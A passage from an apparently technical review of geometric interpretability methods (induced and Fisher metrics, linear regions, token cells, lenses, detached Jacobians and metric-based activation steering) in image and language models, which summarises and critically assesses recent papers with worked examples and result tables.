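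The diagonal entry $G_{11}$ is the squared length of the layer's response to a small change in $p_1$. If it is near zero, the layer barely responds to $p_1$ at that input. If $G_{12}$ is zero, the layer keeps $p_1$ and $p_2$ separate by responding to them in perpendicular directions. If $G_{12}^2 = G_{11}G_{22}$, both responses lie along one line, so the layer has merged the two variables.

In the exclusive-or network with $s = x_1 + x_2$ between 0 and 1, all four entries of the induced metric in $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1, so the hidden layer merges the two inputs. If we use the sum $s$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ as the variables, the entry for the sum is 1 and the other three are 0, so the layer keeps the sum and discards the difference. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more informative. The metric doesn't determine which variables to use, so researchers have to guess which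 ones matter.

Brandon and colleagues trained small networks on a continuous version of exclusive-or. The inputs are two angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each given as a cosine and a sine, so all possible inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). An angle between 0 and $\pi$ counts as 1 and any other angle as 0, and the network must output the exclusive-or of the two. Only the signs of the sines matter. A trained network with four tanh hidden units gave the cosines weights close to zero, which makes its hidden metric approximately

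$$G_{ij} = \cos\theta_i \cos\theta_j \sum_k w_{ki} w_{kj}\, \mathrm{sech}^4(w_{k1}\sin\theta_1 + w_{k2}\sin\theta_2)$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the weight from $\sin\theta_i$ to unit $k$. At $\theta_1 = \pi/2$, in the middle of a class, the cosine is zero and the layer ignores small changes in $\theta_1$. Near 0 and $\pi$, where $\theta_1$ changes class, the metric is large. They conclude that the layer turns each continuous angle into a nearly binary value.

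The stretching alone doesn't establish this. The factor $\cos\theta_i$ appears whenever a layer uses the sines and ignores the cosines. A linear layer that passed on the two sines would also be most sensitive at 0 and $\pi$, without making anything binary.

Comparing layers gives better evidence. If the task is AND instead of exclusive-or, $\theta_1$ crossing 0 changes the answer only when $\theta_2$ counts as 1. The hidden layer's metric was large near the boundaries of the individual angles, while the output's metric was large only near places where the answer changes. This fits a computation in which the hidden layer classifies each angle and the output combines the results. Exclusive-or can't provide this evidence because every crossing by one angle changes the answer.

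The metric also differed between networks that solved the task in different ways. With large starting weights, a network can fit the data while its hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, which is called *lazy* learning. Small starting weights lead to *rich* learning, in which the hidden layer changes substantially. In networks with 100 hidden units, the rich metric was concentrated near the boundaries, while the lazy one was irregular and large across the torus. When Brandon and colleagues left part of the torus out of training, only the rich networks classified the omitted part correctly. They call their work mostly descriptive, and they did not test whether altering the metric changed generalisation.

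### Recurrent networks

In a *recurrent* network, units feed their activity back to one another over time. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, add time as an extra variable in the metric. They trained one network to report the sign of one of two noisy inputs at the end of each trial. A cue indicated which input mattered.

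Early in a trial, the metric's entries for time and the two inputs were roughly equal. By the end, the entry for time was near zero because the network had settled, and the entry for the irrelevant input had shrunk considerably. So the network first represented both inputs and then discarded the irrelevant one.

Another network received two angles in sequence and had to reproduce them after a delay. It could have held both angles in a torus of fixed shape and rotated the torus to align each angle with the output, or it could have changed the torus's shape. The metric showed that the network compressed the angle it was not currently recalling, and a separate measurement showed that alignment with the output also changed.

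Principal component analysis, which plots activity along the directions where it varies most, revealed the torus but not how distances along it changed. Another common method studies the network's behaviour near the states it settles into, so it can miss what happens before the network settles. Neither 2025 study tested the standard numerical scores for comparing networks. Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that networks with different connections can have the same metric, so a metric does not identify a unique mechanism.

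### Measuring the similarity of two networks

Standard similarity scores compare the hidden vectors that two networks produce for the same inputs. *Procrustes* analysis rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) and *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compare which pairs of inputs each network represents as similar. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compares the networks' induced metrics instead.

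Let $G$ and $G'$ be the two metrics at one input. For a small change $v$ in the task variables, the ratio of its squared lengths is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top G\, v}{v^\top G' v}$$

If $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ratios over all directions, the distance between the metrics is

$$d(G, G') = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

*Metric similarity analysis* averages this over the inputs. The result is 0 if the networks always stretch directions in the same proportions, and close to 1 if one network keeps a direction that the other almost discards.

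Suppose network A preserves all lengths, B doubles them all, and C doubles them in one direction and halves them in the perpendicular one. The distance from A to B is 0, and the distance from A to C is 0.75. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino derive a formula for one version of CKA, with a narrow Gaussian kernel and densely sampled inputs. The formula gives both pairs a similarity of 0.8, so this version of CKA doesn't distinguish a change of scale from a change of shape.

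In experiments, Procrustes scored rich and lazy classifiers as almost identical, but their metric similarity was low compared with that of networks that differed only in their random seeds. Another comparison, on a memory task, was between recurrent networks and *state-space models*, which process sequences mostly through linear steps. RSA scored a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models, whereas the metric-based score reflected differences in both architecture and training.

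In these tests the researchers knew how they had built the networks, but not which algorithms the networks had learned, so a score could recover the training setup without measuring how similar the computations are. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino construct two maps that differ only by very fine ripples. As the ripples shrink, the Procrustes distance goes to 0 and the metric distance goes to 1. They use the example to show a difference that the Procrustes distance fails to detect, but later layers might hardly respond to such small ripples, and the networks would then compute almost the same thing.

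The method also ignores overall stretching, even when the amount of stretching varies between inputs. If two networks differ only in that one magnifies all directions equally near a decision boundary, the distance between them is 0. With a single task variable, the distance is always 0. The definition requires both metrics to be non-degenerate, so it doesn't apply to our exclusive-or network, whose metric gives (1, −1) zero length.

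The biggest practical limitation is that researchers need to know the set of possible inputs and be able to move along it. This is easy when the inputs vary by only two angles, but nobody knows all the variables behind natural photographs. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest blending examples to make low-dimensional slices, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar blends. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) avoids this by comparing models' Fisher metrics around one image. It finds a pair of distortions that maximizes the difference in the models' sensitivities, but the result applies only near that image.

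### Task-induced metrics in vision transformers

A *vision transformer* divides an image into patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. Bond and colleagues study how a model's final output depends on these tokens at an intermediate layer, without assuming anything about the set of possible images. Their metric has about 40 billion entries for a mid-sized model, so they estimate only its strongest directions. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the Jacobian $J$ in decreasing order, the top $r$ directions account for a fraction

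$$\kappa(r) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2}$$

of the total sensitivity. For a model that estimates depth, 20 directions captured about 96%, and each was spread almost evenly over the image. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that summarises each image in one vector, they captured only 33% but were concentrated on a few tokens.

This difference affects whether per-token scores can be useful. Bond and colleagues trained a small network to predict such scores from the tokens alone. Its rankings matched those computed from the Jacobian almost perfectly for DINOv2 (a correlation of 0.998) but poorly for depth (about 0.20).

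They then merged or removed the tokens with the lowest scores and measured the change in the output. The baselines chose tokens at random or with ToMe, which selects tokens that are similar to others. The table shows this change, so smaller values are better. The two tasks use different scales.

| Task | Tokens merged or removed | Random | ToMe | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 summary | 5% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
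| DINOv2 summary | 20% | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| DINOv2 summary | 50% | 3.44 | 3.82 | 2.09 |
| Depth | 5% | 4.59 | 4.29 | 4.88 |
| Depth | 20% | 3.19 | 3.50 | 3.28 |
| Depth | 50% | 3.29 | 4.09 | 3.08 |

The DINOv2 result is good causal evidence, because the tokens that the metric marked as unimportant really could be merged with little effect. However, classification accuracy stayed between 66% and 68% for every method, so the differences hardly mattered for that task. For depth, the abstract emphasises a 25% improvement over ToMe when half the tokens are removed. Random selection also beats ToMe there, and the metric improves on random selection by only about 6%. At 20% or below, random selection does better than the metric. (A version that removes tokens in two stages beat ToMe at every ratio on another depth dataset.)

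### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* shows the smallest meaningful change to an input that would alter the prediction, such as the changes that would make a classifier call a particular cat a dog. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues framed this as a search for an input $x$ that minimises

$$r(x^\star, x) + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), y')$$

Here $x^\star$ is the original input, $r$ measures distance, and $\ell$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ for the desired class $y'$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the class matters relative to distance. If $r$ is ordinary pixel distance, the search tends to find an adversarial example, because decision boundaries lie close to images in directions people can't see.

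One response is to search the *latent space* of a generative model, whose points the model turns into realistic images. Equal steps in this space can change the image by very different amounts, so *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) gives the latent space an induced metric. One version of the metric includes the classifier under study.

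A metric induced by an ordinary classifier doesn't rule out adversarial changes. Suppose a classifier's score is $v + 10n$, where $v$ is a visible feature and $n$ is an invisible pattern. Raising $v$ by 1 or $n$ by 0.1 raises the score by 1. Both changes have length 1 in the metric induced by the score, so minimizing length doesn't favour the visible one. An image can therefore move smoothly towards "dog" in the classifier's features while still looking like a cat.

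Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, take their metric from a different network, one trained to resist adversarial changes. Small pixel changes barely move the features of such a network, so a large change in its features usually requires a visible change in the image. If $h_k$ is the activation of its layer $k$, with $N_k$ entries and Jacobian $J_{h_k}$, the metric on images is

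$$G_R = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, J_{h_k}^\top J_{h_k}$$

and the generator's Jacobian carries it back to latent space. To turn a cat into a dog, the method then works as follows:

- It starts with a path of about ten points in latent space from the cat to a real photograph of a dog. It keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the points between them to minimise the sum of squared steps in the robust features. This approximates a geodesic.
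- It then frees the dog end and adds the classification loss, with a weight that grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, it finds the point on the path closest to the cat that the classifier already calls a dog, makes this the new end, and continues.

Under $G_R$, a direction that barely changes the robust features has a length close to zero. The formula therefore implies that adversarial directions are short if robust training suppresses them, whereas Zaher and colleagues say that this suppression makes them long. In the example above, if the robust features responded only to $v$, the change in $n$ would add no length. The metric can keep a path between two real images smooth, but it can't stop a search from adding an invisible change at the end. Starting from a real dog and shortening the path gradually may do more to prevent this.

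In one of the paper's tests, some of the images produced with a very small fixed weight on the classification loss could be adversarial examples. Only 37% of the final images at this weight stayed in the target class. On a shared set of successful cases, the perceptual change averaged 0.05 at this weight, compared with 0.21 for the standard schedule.

### How well the counterfactuals score

The main comparison used photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. REVISE penalises pixel distance, and VSGD follows only the gradient of the classification loss. RSGD and RSGD-C are reimplementations of the method by Pegios and colleagues. RSGD uses a metric from pixels, and RSGD-C uses one from the classifier's features. FID measures how far the results are from real images of the target class, and LPIPS measures the perceptual change from the original. The robust versions of both scores use an adversarially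 trained network instead of the original one.

| Method | Class changed (%) | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Robust geodesics | 95 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

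The semantic margin is positive when a result is closer to real images of the target class than to other images, measured in the features of a separate robust network. The new method is clearly best on every score except how often it changed the class, where all five methods are similar. The choice of starting dog mattered little. The results for one cat, started from 15 different dogs, differed from each other only about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

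The other methods' large robust LPIPS values are surprising if their main failure is adversarial, because an almost invisible change should score close to zero. The negative margins suggest that REVISE and VSGD often changed the image a lot without making it resemble the target class.

It is also unclear how much the robust metric contributes to these gains, because the new method differs from the others in its starting point and in optimising a whole path too. Zaher and colleagues compared robust and ordinary metrics with everything else held fixed only when interpolating between fixed pairs of images. Paths based on an ordinary ResNet-50 showed fading and abrupt changes, while those based on a robust one looked smoother. They tried the full method with metrics from two robust networks and from different sets of layers, but not with one from an ordinary network. Running it with the ordinary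 ResNet-50 would directly test how much the robust metric contributes.

Even a convincing image of a dog may explain little about the classifier. The method changes the ears, muzzle and fur together, and almost any accurate classifier would call the result a dog. If the classifier relies on a pattern people cannot see, a method designed to avoid such patterns will hide this.

Zaher and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the images, although they describe the metric as aligned with human perception. Researchers have long used induced metrics to predict what people see. For example, *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses the directions that a model's metric stretches most and least to predict which image distortions people will find most and least visible. Researchers could test counterfactuals by training one classifier to rely on an animal's ears and another to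 rely on the background, then asking people to identify each classifier from its counterfactuals.

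## Regions and metrics in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first looks up a fixed vector, called an *embedding*, for each input token. Its layers then update the vector at each position, and the final vector at the last position determines the prediction. Most large language models are *transformers*, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. Several components of a transformer rule out exact linear regions.

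An attention layer updates the vector at one position by adding a weighted sum over the positions it can see:

$$\sum_s \pi_s V x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$ and $V$ is a fixed matrix. The layer would be linear if the weights $\pi_s$ were constant, but the model computes them from inner products of its activations, so the layer in effect multiplies activations together.

Many recent MLP layers also multiply activations, using *gated* units with outputs such as $\mathrm{Swish}(w \cdot x)\,(z \cdot x)$. Replacing Swish with ReLU would not restore linear regions, because the output would be the quadratic function $(w \cdot x)(z \cdot x)$ wherever $w \cdot x > 0$. LayerNorm and similar normalisation steps are not affine either.

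Text inputs also can only change one token at a time, whereas a photograph can change gradually. The network accepts any vectors in place of embeddings, so regions and distances are still well defined between the embeddings of two tokens, even though no text corresponds to the points in between.

| Geometric object | What survives in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Cells of the final space, one per token | Exact |
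| Linear regions of the whole model | Exact only in special cases |
| A linear map that reproduces the output | Exact at one input, but not the derivative |
| Induced metric | Exact for any input vectors, but most match no text |

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) prove that a transformer has linear regions if its input is a single token and its activations are piecewise linear. A single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention layer is linear. However, the transformer in their theorem has no normalisation. They argue separately that normalisation preserves the regions, but a typical layer adds a function of the normalised vector to the original vector. This gives expressions such as $x + Ax/\lVert x \rVert$, which are not affine.

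One way to study linear regions in a network with smooth activations is to substitute a ReLU network that gives nearly the same outputs on a chosen dataset. Many different ReLU networks would do this equally well, each with its own regions, so the regions depend partly on the choice of approximation.

### One cell for each token

The last step of the model is still affine. If $h$ is the final hidden vector after normalisation, token $j$ has the logit

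$$z_j = W_j \cdot h + b_j$$

where $W_j$ is the token's output vector and $b_j$ is its bias, which most recent models omit. Ma and Wolfinger show that this step divides the final space into a power diagram, like the one for a ReLU layer but with one centre per token. The centres and radius terms are

$$c_j = \frac{1}{2} W_j, \qquad \nu_j = b_j + \frac{1}{4} \lVert W_j \rVert^2$$

To check this, expand the power distance:

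$$\lVert h - c_j \rVert^2 - \nu_j = \lVert h \rVert^2 - W_j \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert W_j \rVert^2 - b_j - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert W_j \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - z_j$$

Since $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is the same for every token, the token with the smallest power distance has the highest logit. Each comparison between two tokens' logits is a linear inequality in $h$, so every cell is convex.

A token's cell can be empty. If there are no biases and the token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be higher than all of them.

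The centres are also partly a matter of convention. Centres at $W_j$ with radius terms $\lVert W_j \rVert^2 + 2b_j$ give the same cells. Adding one fixed vector to every $W_j$ also leaves the cells unchanged, as with class templates.

### From a winning token to a concept

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells, and a category such as "pet" as a union of cells. Any linear output layer has such cells, even with random weights, so we can't conclude from the theorem whether the cells correspond to concepts in a trained model.

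A final vector's cell identifies the token the model ranks first, but we need further evidence to say what else the vector represents. After the words "I took my dog for a", the vector should lie in the cell for "walk", although the model has presumably represented a dog. "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different tokens with different cells, but they name the same city. An idea such as honesty may affect which of thousands of tokens comes next.

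That evidence needs a control with meaningless concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reported two patterns in the output vectors of Gemma-2B after *whitening*, which evens out their variance in all directions. The vector for a broad concept such as "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the one for a narrower concept such as "mammal", and categories formed the corners of polytopes.

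Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found both patterns for categories made of random, unrelated words, and also when they replaced the trained output vectors with random ones. "Joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions.

High dimension explains most of this. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Whitening pushes the token vectors further towards being perpendicular. Suppose that three tokens have perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1, and call them a category with the vector $m = (a + b + c)/3$. Then

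$$m \cdot (a - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

whatever the tokens mean. Polytopes are just as easy to get, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the convex hull of a modest number of others.

Ma and Wolfinger trained linear classifiers to separate animal words from plant words, using a version of the token cells as input. On the language model Phi-2, the error was 11.1%, compared with 12.1% for the whitened vectors of Park and colleagues. When they shuffled the two word lists together as a random control, the error rose to about 50%, so the output vectors carry information about the categories.

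The test doesn't show that cells represent this information better than vectors do. On Gemma-2-2B, the whitened vectors had a lower error than the cells, 8.7% against 10.8%. In this test, the extra coordinate $\lVert c_j \rVert^2 - \nu_j$ is supposed to distinguish a cell from a vector. By the formulas above, this coordinate equals $-b_j$, which is zero for every token in a model without output biases.

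They also propose a score for hierarchy, under which token $j$ "dominates" token $k$ if

$$\nu_j - \nu_k - \lVert c_j - c_k \rVert^2 > 0$$

and claim that the cell of $k$ then lies inside the cell of $j$. This can't be right, because the cells are disjoint by definition. The inequality only means that $j$ has the higher logit at the centre of $k$. The proof assumes that $j$ must then win everywhere in the cell of $k$.

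The dominance score depends on more than the model's predictions, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let token A have the output vector 1 and token B have 2, with no biases. B dominates A with a score of 0.5, but A's cell is all negative values of $h$ and B's is all positive values. Subtracting 3 from both output vectors leaves every probability the same but makes A dominate B.

The score may still be a useful statistic. Ma and Wolfinger subtracted an average over random tokens and found that the score then identified members of a category with 59 to 88% accuracy on Phi-2, compared with about 51% for a random control. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy ranged from 45 to 92%. The lengths and directions of output vectors seem to carry some information about hierarchy, but nested cells can't be the reason. It would help to reverse each pair and check that "dog" does not also dominate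 "animal".

### Reading intermediate layers

A *lens* translates a hidden vector from the middle of a model into tokens. The simplest, Logit Lens, applies the output layer to the vector, skipping the remaining layers. Another, Patchscopes, inserts the vector into a separate prompt and records the text the model generates next.

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens runs the remaining layers but makes the position attend only to itself, then reads off the token with the highest logit. In their terms, this token labels the region that contains the vector, and attention to other words moves the vector between regions with different labels. Because the procedure runs the actual model, it doesn't need the piecewise-linear approximation, and its success would not show that the approximation describes the model well.

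On the prompt "The capital of France is", Patchscopes decoded "Paris" from Phi-2 as early as layer 6 of 32, while the other two lenses reached it around layer 24 or 25. Between layers 20 and 25, the top-ranked token under the Geometric Lens was "Paris" without a leading space, until the correct version with a space replaced it. Ma and Wolfinger suggest that the model retrieves the fact before it determines the grammatical form.

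Their main test uses prompts with a misleading opening. In one, the researchers ask the model to imagine a world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then ask which city the Louvre is in. Most models named one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90% of the time. The researchers then took each lens's reading at layer 20 as the answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three sets of prompts, about Paris, London and Berlin.

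| Model | Model's own answer | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0 | 7 | 31 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 25 | 25 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9 | 2 | 26 |

The Geometric Lens does best on all four models. This is good evidence that the vector at layer 20 often contains enough information for the rest of the network to produce the right city. It is weaker evidence that this lens reads the vector more faithfully than the others do, because the lens also stops later layers from attending to the names of the misleading cities, which is a likely source of the error.

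The choice of layer may also matter. Layer 20 was chosen from observations on Phi-2, but it is near the end of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and near the middle of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. It would be fairer to choose the best layer for each lens using a separate set of prompts. It is also unusual for every attention head to attend only to its own position, so the later layers may be receiving inputs unlike any from training.

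### Linear maps that hold at one input

In a ReLU network, the affine map on a region gives both the output and its rate of change. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs a linear map that gives a transformer's output, by dropping the requirement that the map also give the rate of change.

The method runs the model on a prompt and records the value of every nonlinear factor: the attention weights, the divisors used in normalisation and the gates in the MLP layers. It then treats these values as constants and differentiates what is left. The result is the *detached Jacobian*, with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. In models without biases, the matrices reproduce the final hidden vector $y$ from the embeddings $x_i$:

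$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

Golden found a relative error of about one part in a million at standard precision. The method worked on several families of open models, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

For a single Swish unit, the method preserves the output but not the derivative. Swish multiplies $x$ by a gate $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the gate gives a linear map with slope 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly, since $0.881 \times 2 = 1.762$. But the true derivative is 1.091, because raising $x$ also increases the gate value. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the output increases by 0.109, while the frozen map predicts only 0.088.

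The detached Jacobian therefore can't be used to predict how the output would change with a different prompt. Golden acknowledges that the Jacobian changes greatly even a short distance from the original input, but considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are discrete. That is a reasonable defence of using the method to describe the model's behaviour on one prompt. But to explain a prediction, we usually want to know what would have happened if a word had been different, and changing a word also changes the attention weights and gates.

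Exact reproduction is also a weak test. For any non-zero input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly but contains no information about how the network works. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's weights, but it still depends on which factors are frozen. In the gated unit above, Golden freezes $\mathrm{Swish}(w \cdot x)$ and lets $z \cdot x$ vary, so the map responds to the direction $z$. Freezing $z \cdot x$ and the sigmoid inside Swish instead would give the same output with a map that responds to $w$.

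The method divides the output exactly among the input tokens, given the attention weights and gates that the model used. Golden also examined the directions that the matrices amplify most. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden" in the later layers, but they were unintelligible in the early ones. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix. However, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ has only one such direction for any network, so we should compare this concentration with that in an untrained model before we read much into it.

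Golden also tried using the matrices to change what a model writes. A matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" led Qwen 3 8B to continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models.

### Distances between prompts

The Fisher metric can be computed from derivatives alone, so it is easier to apply to language models than linear regions are. Cavanagh and colleagues tested whether it measures how much a change in wording alters a model's reply. They took 200 messages that a customer might send to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token. Including the originals, this gave 10,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B.

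For each pair of prompts from the same message, they compared several distances with the change in next-token probabilities, measured by a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table gives the average rank correlation between each distance and this change. For the last row, they summed Fisher lengths over five segments of the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings.

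| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher length at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of Fisher lengths at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Much of the rise from 0.21 to 0.84 follows from how the distances are defined. With small enough steps, the path length is the length of the route that the predicted probabilities take as one prompt turns into the other, and this route starts and ends at the two distributions being compared. If every route were direct, its length would give the distance between them, and the ranking would be nearly perfect. The high correlation therefore shows that the routes are fairly direct, or at least indirect to a similar degree.

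The choice of the Fisher metric contributes little to the rise. Measuring the same route by Euclidean distance between probabilities already gives 0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B. The test also put the Euclidean baseline at a disadvantage, because the researchers replaced each token with one of its nearest neighbours, which made most of the edits about the same size. The link between Fisher length and divergence holds for any smooth network, trained or not, so an untrained copy of each model would be a useful control.

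Cavanagh and colleagues point out that the path length doesn't save computation either, because it takes six passes with derivatives, while one ordinary pass through the edited prompt gives the exact answer. Only a metric computed at the original prompt could *predict* the effect of an edit, and its results were mixed. When they ranked the 50 edits of each message by this metric, the correlation was 0.35 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen3-0.6B it was 0.22, compared with 0.21.

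In one Qwen3 example where the prediction fails, changing "you" to "Vous" in a message about a stolen card switched the whole reply to French, the largest effect of any edit to that message. This edit ranked 26th of 50 by the metric at the original prompt and second by path length. A linear approximation at the original wording can't be expected to predict a change of language.

More surprisingly, halfway along a typical path between tokens, the Fisher length of the same small step was about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3-0.6B and about four times in GPT-2 small. So the models are unusually sensitive to small changes in embeddings that match no token. Researchers who study a language model by blending embeddings could mistake this sensitivity for a property of real text, much as blended photographs can mislead researchers studying image classifiers.

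### Steering with a metric

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden activations. The usual methods choose a direction and treat distance in activation space as Euclidean. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Fisher metric to find a change that has the intended effect and disturbs the rest of the prediction as little as possible.

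Let $q$ be the gradient of a score for the desired concept, and let $G$ be the Fisher metric on the activations. The problem is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G \delta$, the approximate divergence caused by a change $\delta$, while fixing the gain in the score at $q \cdot \delta = \rho$. When $G$ is invertible, the solution is

$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\, G^{-1} q$$

For example, suppose $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, $q = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 1$. The Euclidean step is (0.5, 0.5) and causes a divergence of about 12.6. The formula gives a step of roughly (0.01, 0.99), which raises the score by the same amount but causes a divergence of about 0.5.

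In GPT-2 small, the metric differed from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix by more than 97% at every layer studied. Confident predictions alone could produce a difference this large. If only two next tokens are plausible, the probabilities can shift only between them, so the metric has one non-zero eigenvalue. With 768 dimensions, such a matrix differs from the nearest multiple of the identity by 99.9%. The figure shows that Euclidean distance is a poor guide to changes in the output, but it reveals little about how the model organises what it has learned.

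The steering tests used three changes of verb form, such as from "run" to "runs". Wang and colleagues adjusted each method until it gave the new form the same probability, then measured the divergence among unrelated tokens. In the cleanest comparison, they replaced $G$ with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the procedure the same. In GPT-2 small, this Euclidean version typically caused 1.3 times as much divergence among unrelated tokens as the version with $G$. In the larger models, where they used an approximate metric, the ratio was 1.8 in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in those of Qwen3-8B. The difference was not significant in the deepest layers tested on these two models.

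We would expect a method that minimises divergence to do well when judged by divergence. In the experiments, the advantage also held for changes large enough to be useful, which the theory for small changes can't guarantee. The experiments don't show whether the method preserves qualities that the metric leaves out, such as the accuracy of a long answer. Verb forms are also much simpler than the behaviours people usually want to steer, such as refusal or truthfulness.

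*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used a metric to choose a whole path through the activation space. It built on *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which reported that steering along a curve fitted to a model's activations gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. The same paper also searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, and the resulting paths resembled the fitted curve ($R^2$ = 0.77 for days of the week).

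Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce distances between the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, and used the metric this network induces to find geodesics. They then moved the model's activations from one answer to another, for instance from Monday to Thursday. The table shows how much the outputs along the way differed from natural ones, so lower is better.

| Task | Possible answers | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned metric |
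|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned metric did much better on weekdays and months and worse on letters and ages, though it put more probability on the intended answer in all four tasks.

The methods changed different parts of the activations, so the gains cannot be credited to the metric. The straight line and the fitted curve altered only 64 dimensions, while the learned metric's path replaced all 4,096. In the weekday task, a weekday was the model's top choice at only 4 or 5% of the points on the two baseline paths. Versions of the learned-metric method trained within the same 64 dimensions did no better than a straight line.

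Oozeer and colleagues did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions as a control, which they list as future work. They also computed the exact output metric for weekdays and found almost the same paths as with the learned metric. This similarity suggests that the learned metric is a good substitute, but it could also arise if both sets of paths stay close to a straight line.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Cavanagh and colleagues computed the prompt metric for models with 124 million and 0.6 billion parameters, but did not test whether their results hold for larger ones. Work on the activation metrics covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, mostly through approximations, and the Geometric Lens covers models with up to 9 billion. Golden's method has run on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't measure distance. None of these groups tested a metric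 on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how these metrics behave in the largest models in use today.
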